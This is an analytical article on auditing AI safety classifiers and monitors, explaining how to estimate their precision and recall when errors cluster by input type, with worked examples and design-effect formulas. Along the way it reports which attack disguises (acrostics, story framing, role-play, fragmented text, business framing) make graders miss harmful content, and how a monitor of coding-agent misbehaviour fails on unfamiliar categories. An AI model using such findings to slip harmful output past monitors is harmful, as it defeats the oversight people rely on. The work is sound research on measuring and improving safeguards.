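# Estimating the error rates of AI safety classifiers from audited samples when errors cluster

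## What does an audit of a safety classifier estimate?

A safety classifier is a program that reads what someone sent to an AI system, or what the system sent back, and labels it harmful or harmless. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models working from a written policy. In papers and company documents, they go by judges, monitors, filters or moderation models, mostly depending on the job they do. "Safety grader" here means any of them. A grader flags an item when it labels the item harmful.

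Safety classifiers flag some harmless items and miss some harmful ones, and their labels alone don't show how many. In an audit, people read a sample of the labeled items and decide for themselves which are harmful. Comparing their decisions with the classifier's labels gives an estimate of how often it is wrong across all the items. The textbook formulas for the uncertainty of this estimate assume that errors on different items are independent. That assumption is doubtful if a classifier that mislabels one request framed as fiction tends to mislabel similar requests too.

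### Where the labels go

One use of safety classifiers is scoring benchmarks. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the model, language-model graders label each answer to a set of test prompts by whether it broke the company's content policy. OpenAI ran the same graders on its jailbreak tests, which use known tricks to try to get the model to answer forbidden requests. The safety scores for both sets of tests are counts of grader labels, so a grader that consistently misses some kind of violation makes the model look safer than it is.

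Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to test it, can produce far more conversations than anyone can read. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's red team had almost a million conversations with GPT-5. At that scale, a program has to do at least the first round of sorting.

Safety classifiers also filter live traffic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one set of graders that checks the request before the image model runs and another that checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A false alarm here blocks an ordinary request, and a miss lets the user see a harmful picture. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run. This flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flags were right or how much harmful traffic the filter missed.

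### Four outcomes and five rates

Every graded item falls into one of four categories, depending on the grader's label and the true label. Suppose a log holds 100,000 chatbot responses, of which the grader flagged 2,000. Assume for now that we know every response's true label.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 97,200 | 98,000 |
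| Total | 2,400 | 97,600 | 100,000 |

The 400 are false alarms, or false positives. The 800 are misses, or false negatives. Five rates follow from the table:

| Rate | Definition | On the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | share of harmful items that the grader flags | 1,600 / 2,400 = 0.667 |
| False negative rate | share of harmful items that the grader leaves unflagged | 800 / 2,400 = 0.333 |
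| False positive rate | share of harmless items that the grader flags | 400 / 97,600 = 0.004 |
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 2,400 / 100,000 = 0.024 |

The false negative rate is one minus recall. Precision and the false positive rate have no such simple relation, although both involve the same 400 false alarms, which make up 20% of the flags but only 0.4% of the harmless responses. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 98.8%, which is only slightly better than the 97.6% a grader would score by never flagging anything.

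The responses in the log answer prompts from 200 templates, with 500 responses to each, a grouping that the table does not show. A template is a fixed form of words with a gap for the request, such as "Write a scene in which an old burglar teaches his nephew to ...". Four of the templates frame the request as fiction in this way. The grader flags none of their 2,000 responses, although 600 are harmful. These four templates therefore account for three quarters of all the misses but only 2% of the log. Recall is zero on these templates. On the other 196, the grader catches 1,600 of 1,800 harmful responses, a recall of 0.889. The overall recall of 0.667 is a correct average, but a team that wants to repair the grader would learn more from the results on the four templates.

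### Why recall costs more than precision

In practice nobody has the "truly harmful" column. An auditor can read the number of flagged items, F, and the number of unflagged items, U, straight off the log. Two quantities remain unknown: p, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and q, the share of unflagged items that are harmful. The first of these is precision. Recall needs both:

recall = Fp / (Fp + Uq)

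Fp is the number of harmful items the grader caught, and Uq is the number it missed. In the example log, F is 2,000 and p is 0.80, so the grader caught 1,600 harmful items. U is 98,000 and q is 800/98,000, or about 0.0082, so it missed 800. The fraction caught is again 1,600/2,400.

An auditor can estimate p from a fairly small sample of flagged responses, without reviewing any unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 would contain about 400 harmful responses and 100 false alarms, enough of each that the estimate would usually be within about 0.03 of 0.80.

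To estimate q, an auditor has to look for misses among the unflagged responses, where harm is rare. A random sample of 500 of the 98,000 unflagged responses contains about four misses on average, three of them from the fiction templates, but any one audit could easily find two or seven. Even if the auditor knew p exactly, finding two misses would lead to an estimate of 392 misses among all unflagged responses and a recall of 0.80, while finding seven would lead to estimates of 1,372 and 0.54. About one such audit in sixty would find no misses, giving an estimated recall of 100%. Reviewers would have to read roughly 12,250 responses to find a hundred misses this way.

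Real traffic can be harsher than the example. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns on ordinary traffic would count as potential harassment under its policy, before any outside filter steps in. That is one turn in roughly 1,800, so a random 500 would most likely contain none. (Automatic labels produced even this estimate, and OpenAI calls the method experimental.)

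Reviewing only the flagged items gives no information about q, even though most of the harmful material is there. Any recall figure depends on some way of finding harmful items that the grader did not flag, so it's worth checking how those items were found for each published figure.

### What developers publish

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports both a monitor's recall and the number of cases behind that figure. The monitor reads transcripts of AI coding agents working inside the company and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3, and the monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It rated each transcript ten times, so the percentage corresponds to 205 of 210 ratings, but only 21 cases have a reference label. The five failures could all come from one transcript that the monitor got wrong five times out of ten, or from five transcripts that it got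 wrong once each. These two patterns have rather different implications for how the monitor would rate the next severe case.

OpenAI also labelled 63 transcripts as borderline severity 3. Recall on these fell to 69% at the severity 3 threshold, though the monitor rated 98.2% of them 2 or higher. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor rates 3 or 4, so a borderline case rated 2 will usually go unread.

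OpenAI does not explain how the 21 transcripts were found. If a similar monitor found them, the set is unlikely to include kinds of misbehaviour that such monitors miss, and the recall figure is too high. In one experiment, OpenAI deleted the description of one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and re-ran the monitor on examples from that category. The monitor still rated less than half of the severity 3 traffic as severity 3. The 97.6% figure therefore looks like a fair description of how the monitor performs on familiar kinds of misbehaviour, but it is a poor guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds.

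Other documents provide less information. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that a monitor for deception had an estimated precision of 81% and recall of 84% on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but didn't state how many conversations the set held or what share of them were deceptive. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free grader that returns an overall flag, a flag for each of thirteen categories, and a score for each category. A score becomes a flag at some cutoff, and a lower cutoff means fewer misses and more false alarms. The document reports performance as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible cutoff. This area ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It is useful for comparing two graders, but developers can't work out the precision or recall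 of the flags from it.

### The wrong denominator

Even a careful audit can mislead when somebody divides by the wrong total. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, propose a defence for language models that take speech as input, and they use a language-model grader to count how many attacks get through. To check the grader they had people label 500 responses. The sample covered five speech models, with and without the defence, plus two extra attack methods on one of them. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or what the grader had decided. As audits of this kind go it is a good design, and the paper prints the full table:

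| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

In Lin and colleagues' sample of 500 responses, the grader missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones, so its false negative rate is 1.6%. They report 0.6% because they divide by all 500, including the 314 harmless responses, which cannot produce false negatives. The grader also flagged 43 harmless responses, which is 13.7% of the harmless responses (the false positive rate), 19% of its 226 flags, and 8.6% of the sample.

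Dividing the misses by all items instead of by the harmful ones is fairly harmless in this sample, because 1.6% is still a low rate, but it would be a serious error on live traffic. It multiplies the false negative rate by the prevalence. Prevalence among the 500 responses was 37%, so the rate shrank by a factor of 2.7. In the example log, prevalence is 2.4%, so the rate would shrink by a factor of about 42, and a grader that misses a third of the harmful items would appear to have a false negative rate of 0.8%.

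The grader's precision on the 500 responses is 183 of 226, or 81%, but this figure depends heavily on more than a third of the sample being harmful. If the same grader, with the same recall and false positive rate, were run on a log of 100,000 responses of which 2,400 were harmful, it would flag about 2,361 of the harmful responses and about 13,366 harmless ones, for a precision of 15%. The stratified sample is fine for comparing the grader's labels with human ones, but its 81% is not an estimate of precision on any deployment's traffic. The 81% that OpenAI published for its deception monitor is hard to interpret for the same reason.

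In all 43 false alarms, the speech model refused the request and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, and the grader flagged the response because of its topic. Lin and colleagues rightly call this a systematic bias rather than random noise, and conclude that their published attack success rates are upper bounds. This holds for the pooled sample, where the grader flagged 226 responses and people found 186 harmful. It would hold for each model and attack separately only if false alarms outnumber misses in each one, and the pooled table doesn't show whether they do.

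Denominators can even reverse a comparison. OpenAI tested the filters around its image generator in an instant mode and a slower "thinking" mode, using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures:

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Violating images that the filters caught | 658 | 406 |
| Recall of the filters | 96.1% | 87.5% |
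| Misses as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI reports both the last row, which measures the whole product under attack, and recall, which measures the graders. Thinking mode is very slightly safer by the last row, even though its filters miss more than three times as large a share of the violating images, because the generator produces far fewer violating images in that mode. The "violating" row comes from another automated grader rather than human reviewers. That grader judged each image ten times and OpenAI took the consensus, so the recall figures measure agreement with it. Violating images were also so rare in thinking mode that OpenAI had to run the same prompts again to collect enough of them.

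### The same problem in record matching

Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they match records. A census office may hold two files on the same population with no shared identity number, and need to work out which records in the two files belong to the same person. A linkage program compares pairs of records on fields such as name, date of birth and postcode, and gives each pair a match weight, a score that is higher the more likely the two records belong to one person. The program links pairs above a cutoff and rejects the rest. To find out how often it is wrong, staff inspect pairs and decide for themselves whether they match. This is called clerical review. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto gold standard for judging a linkage and as extremely time-consuming, above all when a record has several plausible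 partners. The paper's test file of 50,000 records contains about 1.25 billion possible pairs. Rules that compare only records with something in common cut this to about 478,000, which is still far too many to read.

A link corresponds to a flag, a false link to a false alarm, and a true match among the rejected pairs to a miss. *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage* (Smith, Gammon and colleagues, 2016) defines precision and recall as above. It reports a re-run of an automatic matching of the 2011 census of England and Wales to a follow-up survey, with an earlier clerical matching taken as the truth. The program made 619,458 links, of which 0.22% were false. It also rejected just over 4 million pairs at the last stage, and 16,000 of those, or 0.40%, were true matches. A random sample of 500 rejected pairs would contain about two true matches. The rejected pairs resemble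 the unflagged pile of the example log, but with misses half as common. The paper's main remedy is to sort the pairs into groups by match weight and other features, then decide how many pairs clerks should read from each group.

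## Do the errors of safety graders cluster by type of input?

The example log, in which four fiction-framed templates account for three quarters of the grader's misses, is invented. A real grader's mistakes could in principle be spread evenly across its inputs. Since 2025, several research groups have checked graders against reference labels on different kinds of input, and most found that error rates differed widely from one kind to another.

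These results bear on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a grader's error rate differs between known types, which an auditor can list before the audit starts, such as languages or published attack methods. The second is that errors also cluster within unnamed types, which nobody has thought to list. For example, a grader might miss nearly every harmful answer written as a museum label, and no audit plan would include museum labels as a type. An auditor can sample a known type separately and estimate its error rate, but an unnamed type shows up in the sample, if at all, as a few misses that look unrelated.

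### Style and disguise

The effect of style is easiest to see when the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses with existing human labels, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels, made without sight of the old ones, matched them on 99% or more of the responses in every style. Four open graders then labelled all the versions. One of them comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Their misses among the 50 harmful responses were:

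| Grader | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Putting responses in story form raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 12% to 36%, although people saw no change in harmfulness. With only 50 harmful responses, the new rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, but the sample is enough to show an increase because the same responses appear in both versions. The least favourable case for that conclusion is that the classifier caught all six of its original misses in story form and missed 18 others. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could well be chance.

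False alarms fell too. The HarmBench classifier flagged 11 of the 50 harmless originals but only 7 of the story versions, and the counts for ShieldGemma and WildGuard also dropped. These three graders seem to flag less of everything once it reads like a story. Llama Guard went the other way, from 6 false alarms to 9. So a style that hides harm from one grader may not hide it from another. (People who set out to fool a grader can raise its miss rate much further than a change of style does.)

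Disguises that break up the harmful text have a larger effect. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky queries in Chinese and applied 21 transformations to them, such as role-play, translation, encoding and splitting the text into fragments. Four chat models produced 35,508 responses to the transformed queries, and seven graders labelled the responses. Overall recall ranged from 23% for WildGuard to 64% for YuFeng-XGuard.

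Two of the transformations are acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the harmful phrase. The seven graders had recalls between 0.7% and 13.8% on one and between 1.3% and 26.4% on the other. Acrostics make up 6% of the responses but 24% of the harmful ones (1,722 of 7,040). Even if YuFeng-XGuard had the best recall on both, it missed at least 1,360 of the harmful acrostics, more than half of its roughly 2,570 misses. Its recall on the other 19 transformations must therefore be at least 77%. This concentration of misses is close to the pattern in the example log.

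False alarms also cluster in this data. The grader PolyGuard flagged about 99% or more of the harmless responses to three of the role-play transformations. The median grader flagged 42% of the harmless responses when the chat model had to piece the query together from fragments.

Disagreement with the reference labels varies much less when the same responses are sorted by harm category. Every grader except PolyGuard disagreed with the labels on between 14% and 24% of the responses in each of the seven categories. An auditor who sampled only by topic would see modest differences and might never learn about the acrostics, because every topic contains some.

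Some of the graders' apparent errors may come from the reference labels. Yang and colleagues obtained these labels from four other language models, and three experts checked samples, reading a larger share where the models had disagreed. A mistake shared by the four models could therefore look like a cluster of grader errors. The labels also follow a strict policy. In one example, a chat model faithfully translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures, and the reference label is "unsafe" because the response adds no warning. A grader that follows a different policy will be counted as missing such cases even when it works as intended. This may explain some of the acrostic misses, though recalls near 1% are hard to explain by policy alone.

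On one kind of acrostic, the four chat models gave unsafe responses 91% of the time. This rate measures how well the attack works on chat models, not how often the graders err. But the graders also err often on these acrostics, and the combination is particularly damaging to a recall figure.

### Attack method, topic and answering model

Many graders screen the request before any model answers it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open graders of this kind on 1,445 prompts. The share of harmful prompts that they let through, averaged over graders, varied enormously:

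| Type of prompt | Prompts | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at the edge of the policy | 10 | 87.8% |
| Business framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| Social engineering | 10 | 82.2% |
| Multi-step requests | 10 | 81.1% |
| Research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild | 401 | 45.9% |
| Known jailbreak techniques | 299 | 45.0% |
| JailbreakBench, a public benchmark | 100 | 7.8–24.4% by category |

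Young created the prompts in the first five rows for the study, and he acknowledges that this may favour attacks he expected to succeed. Three of the rows have ten prompts each. Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many people would call that a harmless question. Still, the best grader on the business-framed prompts caught only seven of the 28, and the published average implies that all the others together caught one or two.

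Young also reports that accuracy fell on the new prompts for every grader he compares. For some graders, the mix of prompts explains the drop. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones, but the public pool includes 500 harmless conversations, nearly all of which this grader lets through. Calculating from its separate accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts shows that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was equally poor on both. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate grader overall, gives about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, a large difference between types that the mix of prompts doesn't explain.

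*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared both attack methods and answering models. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open chat models in five ways. The simplest was to ask directly, and the other four were attacks. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE uses a grader's scores to guide the optimisation. PAIR has a second model reword the request repeatedly, and best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly garbled versions of it. People scored 6,642 of the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful.

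The researchers compared four graders on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful and half harmless within each pairing of attack and chat model, so random guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for those from Gemma-27B. JailJudge, another grader, could barely rank harmful Llama responses above harmless ones. Its ranking scores ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, where 0.5 is chance. Responses from the smaller chat models were slightly harder to grade on average. Accuracy also varied by harm category, but the paper shows these differences only in a chart, without the values.

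Accuracy also varied by request. Keeping only the 41 of 100 requests that the graders handled best raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (elsewhere the paper gives the starting point as 53%). Some of that gain is luck, because each request has only a few dozen responses and some requests will score well by chance. The share of harmful responses also complicates the comparison, because the researchers balanced it by attack and chat model but not by request or category. A grader that flags almost everything will look accurate on requests where most responses are harmful and inaccurate where few are, even if it treats all requests alike.

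Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that one grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so their conclusion that graders do little better than chance on responses to attacks in general is too broad. They limited the labelling because most attacks fail, and reading thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Because of this selection, every harmless response in the set is one that StrongREJECT misclassified, and the set lacks the ordinary refusals that graders mostly get right. The selection also rules out any estimate of StrongREJECT's recall, since nobody looked for harmful responses among those it passed. For the other four graders, the set measures recall only on harm that StrongREJECT catches.

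The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 5,205 of 6,642 is 78%. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also says that the number of responses falls from score 1 through to score 5. Scores 3, 4 and 5 together can then hold at most 60% of the responses, so 78% cannot be harmful. If the percentages are swapped, StrongREJECT had a precision of about 22% on the labelled responses, not 78%. Anyone quoting the figure should first recount it from the published data.

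### Language

There is less evidence on language. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten chat models 500 prompts in each of twelve South Asian languages and used GPT-4o to grade the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 responses, spread evenly across the languages. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi.

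The highest and lowest kappas among the twelve languages differ by 0.12, which is about what sampling noise would produce. With some 250 responses per language, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so twelve languages with identical true agreement would typically show a difference of about 0.13. Agreement was highest in Hindi and Bengali and lowest in Punjabi and Nepali, as one might expect if GPT-4o were weaker in languages with less training text. Language may have an effect, but this audit is too small to establish it. Agreement varied slightly more by prompt category, from 0.56 on deliberately ambiguous prompts to 0.71 on harmful instructions.

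Kappa isn't an error rate either. It counts a missed unsafe response the same as any other disagreement, and it depends on how common each label is. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 responses for specific errors and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe. They report this as 8.25% false negatives, but they again divide by all the responses instead of only the unsafe ones, so the true rate must be higher. They say that harmful responses go undetected in lower-resource languages but give no error rates by language.

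The paper's most prominent result is that only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in every language. This mainly reflects the chat models' behavior. They can give a safe answer in Hindi and an unsafe one in Odia, so the labels would differ even if GPT-4o graded every response correctly.

### Do different graders fail on the same items?

All seven graders missed most of the harmful acrostics. This is a bad sign for using a second grader to find what the first one missed, or for having an audit look for misses where the two disagree, because both methods rely on graders having different weak spots.

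Young counts 291 prompts that at least seven of his ten graders got wrong. If each grader had failed on harmful prompts independently, at its own overall rate, the expected number would be about 140. Differences between prompt types explain part of the excess, because at least seven graders usually get a business-framed prompt wrong but rarely one from an easy benchmark. Most of the 291 were role-play jailbreaks or research-framed requests.

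Schwinn and colleagues tested whether graders' errors overlap by holding out one grader at a time and looking at the responses that the other three had all labelled wrongly. Three graders with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses. This is evidence of shared failures, as the researchers conclude, but a common tendency to over-flag could produce much of the drop by itself. If every grader flagged 90% of harmful responses and 85% of harmless ones, and their errors were otherwise independent, each would be right 52.5% of the time on the balanced set. A response that three of them labelled wrongly would almost certainly be harmless, and the fourth would have a 15% chance of labelling it correctly. To distinguish general over-flagging from shared difficulty with particular kinds of response, one would need to repeat the comparison separately for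 harmless and harmful responses.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) controls for each grader's habits, but on a task unrelated to safety. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine graders equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% that would be expected from nine independent models with the same individual habits.

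Ambiguity in the sentences explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Two other sets of sentence problems gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective graders, and a task of choosing the better of two answers gave 2.0. The number could differ for a panel of safety graders, but the safety studies point in the same direction, and agreement among several graders is weak evidence that a label is right.

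### Types that nobody has named

These studies are good evidence that error rates differ between known types of input. The acrostics are the clearest example, and the rewritten stories show that style itself can cause the difference. Young's categories also support this, though the numbers of prompts are small. The results by language are inconclusive. Most of the graders studied are open models of modest size, so the specific rates may not apply to the graders large developers run on their own traffic.

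The evidence on unnamed types is indirect. Kohli shows that graders fail together on certain items for reasons beyond human disagreement, but an audit of a single grader depends on how its errors correlate across items. All nine models could have misjudged the same 51 sentence pairs for 51 unrelated reasons, in which case any one model's errors would still be independent from item to item. The reasons probably weren't all unrelated, because in about half of these failures the models wrongly labeled the pair a contradiction. That pattern was found only after the labels had been collected, which is how an auditor would normally discover an unnamed type.

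OpenAI came closer to a direct test by deleting categories from its coding-agent monitor's instructions. Each deleted category simulated a type of input that the policy's writers had overlooked, and the monitor's errors did cluster in those categories. The experiment can't measure how many overlooked types a real log contains, or how large they are.

An auditor would like to have an intracluster correlation (ICC), which measures how much more alike two items of the same type are in being graded rightly or wrongly than two items drawn at random. None of the six studies above reports one for the errors of safety graders. Yang and colleagues have published every transformed response with the name of its transformation and the output of all seven graders, so anyone could calculate a first estimate of the ICC for transformations. They withheld the codes that link each query to one of 269 policy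 points, which makes it hard to check whether errors also cluster by policy point. An ICC from this data would describe a benchmark in which the researchers decided how many items each type contains, and live traffic may have a very different mix.

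## When does clustering make an audit less certain, and by how much?

Clustered errors make some audits less certain and have no effect on others, depending on how the auditor draws the sample and whether the result has to hold for inputs outside the log.

### One log or future inputs

Suppose an auditor wants to know the grader's precision on the example log only. Every label in the log is already right or wrong, so the only randomness is in which responses the auditor reviews. If the auditor picks 400 of the 2,000 flagged responses at random, each pick has a 20% chance of being a false alarm, whether the false alarms fill forty templates or are scattered over all 196 that have flags. This is because picking one response from a template doesn't make the next pick more likely to come from the same template. The usual variance of a proportion, p(1 − p)/n, therefore applies. At a precision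 of 0.80, the standard error is 2 points and the 95% half-width is 3.9 points, so about 95% of such samples would give an estimate within 3.9 points of the true precision.

Clustering makes an audit less certain if the auditor samples whole templates, because a template full of false alarms is then either included in full or left out. It also does so if the auditor wants to estimate precision on templates that users haven't written yet. The templates in the log are then only a sample of those people might write, and another 200 would have had somewhat different error rates. Reading every flagged response would settle the precision on the log but would not remove the uncertainty about new templates.

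In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make this argument to economists, who often widen their standard errors whenever observations fall into groups. They simulated ten million people in 100 groups, with a treatment effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the other half, and drew a random 1% of the people. In one such sample, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the ordinary standard error gave accurate confidence intervals, while the clustered one gave intervals that were far too wide. To choose between them, one has to know how the researchers drew the sample and whether the population contains groups that the sample lacks. The sample alone could not have shown which was right, because the effects did differ between groups.

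Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, draws the same distinction for text classifiers, based on whether anyone will apply the classifier to texts outside the collection that supplied the labelled sample. Safety graders are often used this way. A report on last month's traffic concerns a fixed log, but a decision to keep using the grader next month depends on how it performs on new inputs.

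### The design effect

To see how much certainty clustering costs, take m flagged responses from one template and score each as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is a false alarm. Each score has mean p, the precision, and variance p(1 − p). The ICC, written ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two responses from the same template:

ρ = [P(both harmful) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.3, a flagged response from anywhere in the log has a 20% chance of being a false alarm. If a reviewer has just found one false alarm in a template, the next flagged response from that template has a 44% chance of being one too.

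The variance of the template's total is the sum of the m separate variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(total) = m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the auditor picks k templates independently, the estimated precision is the sum of k such totals divided by km. Its variance is

[p(1 − p) / km] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent responses. The second is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965. The effective sample size is the number of reviewed responses divided by the design effect. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1, so clustering doesn't increase the variance. If ρ is 1, every response in a template has the same score, so the design effect is m and reviewing a second response from the template adds no information.

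Suppose the auditor reviews 400 flagged responses from 40 random templates, ten from each, and finds a precision of 0.80. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 responses are worth about 108 independent ones, and the half-width grows by the square root of 3.7, from 3.9 to 7.5 points. Other ways of choosing the responses do better:

| Flagged responses reviewed | Half-width for this log | Half-width for new templates |
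|---|---|---|
| 400 picked at random | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Ten from each of 40 random templates (400) | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Two from each of the 196 templates with flags (392) | 3.3 points | 4.5 points |
| All 2,000 | 0 | 3.4 points |

The table is based on an even spread of flags, about ten to a template. Apart from the zero entry, its figures do not include finite-population corrections, which reduce the uncertainty when a sample covers much of the log. A sample of forty templates covers about a fifth of those with flags, so the correction would cut the 7.5 points for this log to about 6.7. It would not change the figure for new templates. Reading all 2,000 flags takes five times as much work as reading two per template, but reduces the uncertainty for new templates only from 4.5 to 3.4 points.

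The formula also covers repeated ratings of the same item. For example, OpenAI's coding-agent monitor rated each of 21 severe transcripts ten times. Those 210 ratings are worth between 21 and 210 independent ones. They are worth 21 if the monitor always rates a given transcript the same way, and 210 if its ratings of one transcript are no more alike than its ratings of different transcripts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar case from the model card for Claude 2, where Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response or the ICC within prompts. Kaur finds that developers hardly ever publish what a reader would need to work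 out the effective sample size.

Published ICCs from similar tests give a rough idea of how much precision an audit could lose to clustering, though none of them concerns a safety grader's errors. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, used 120 prompts with 20 answers each. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median ICC of the difference between two models was only 0.001, but the clusters were so large that the design effect was still 1.88. One pair had an ICC near 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. A small ICC therefore has little effect only when the auditor takes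 few items from each cluster.

### Templates of unequal size

Real templates rarely contribute the same number of responses. If template j contributes mⱼ of them, adding up the variances of the totals gives

design effect = 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ

The quantity m̃ is an average template size that gives more weight to large templates, because they contain more pairs of related responses. It equals the ordinary mean multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same formula for medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment.

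Anglin considers the ordinary mean a reasonable substitute for m̃. That holds in Anglin's simulations, where one setting has an average of 30 texts per person with a standard deviation of 5, so CV² is only about 0.03. The mean can be a poor substitute when cluster sizes vary more. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) simulated clusters of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 items with an ICC of 0.5. The mean size was 3.76 and m̃ was 8.53, and using the mean understated the standard deviation by 29%. In the worked example, if half of the 40 templates contributed 2 flagged responses each and half contributed 18, the mean would still be ten, but m̃ would be 16.4, the design effect 5.6, and the half-width 9.3 points instead of 7.5.

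The formula assumes that a template's size is unrelated to its error rate. This is doubtful for flagged responses, because a template that sets off false alarms will have more flags. Noonan examined a dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions in which size and score were related in this way. The formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation by 5.55, but resampling whole questions gave 4.46. In other data, the formula could underestimate the effect instead.

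When templates differ in size, the auditor also has to decide what "precision on new templates" means. It could be the average over future responses, in which popular templates dominate, or the average over future templates, each counted once. In Noonan's dataset, switching between these averages changed the measured share from 0.891 to 0.841, more than the sampling error of many audits.

### Why recall suffers more

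In the example log, the design effect for precision can't get very large, because the grader flags only about ten responses per template. Each template has about 490 unflagged responses, and four of the 200 templates contain three quarters of the misses.

Suppose the auditor picks 20 templates at random and has people read every response the grader left unflagged in them, about 9,800 in all. The probability that all four fiction-framed templates stay out of the sample is

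(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.65

In these audits the reviewers find about one miss per template, some 20 in total. If they also check the flagged responses, they find about 163 harmful ones that the grader caught, so the auditor reports a recall near 0.89. The true figure is 0.667. The remaining audits go wrong in the opposite direction. Assuming that each fiction template contains 150 misses, the possible results are roughly these:

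| Fiction templates in the sample | Probability | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.89 |
| One | 30% | 0.48 |
| Two | 5% | 0.32 |
| Three or four | 0.3% | below 0.25 |

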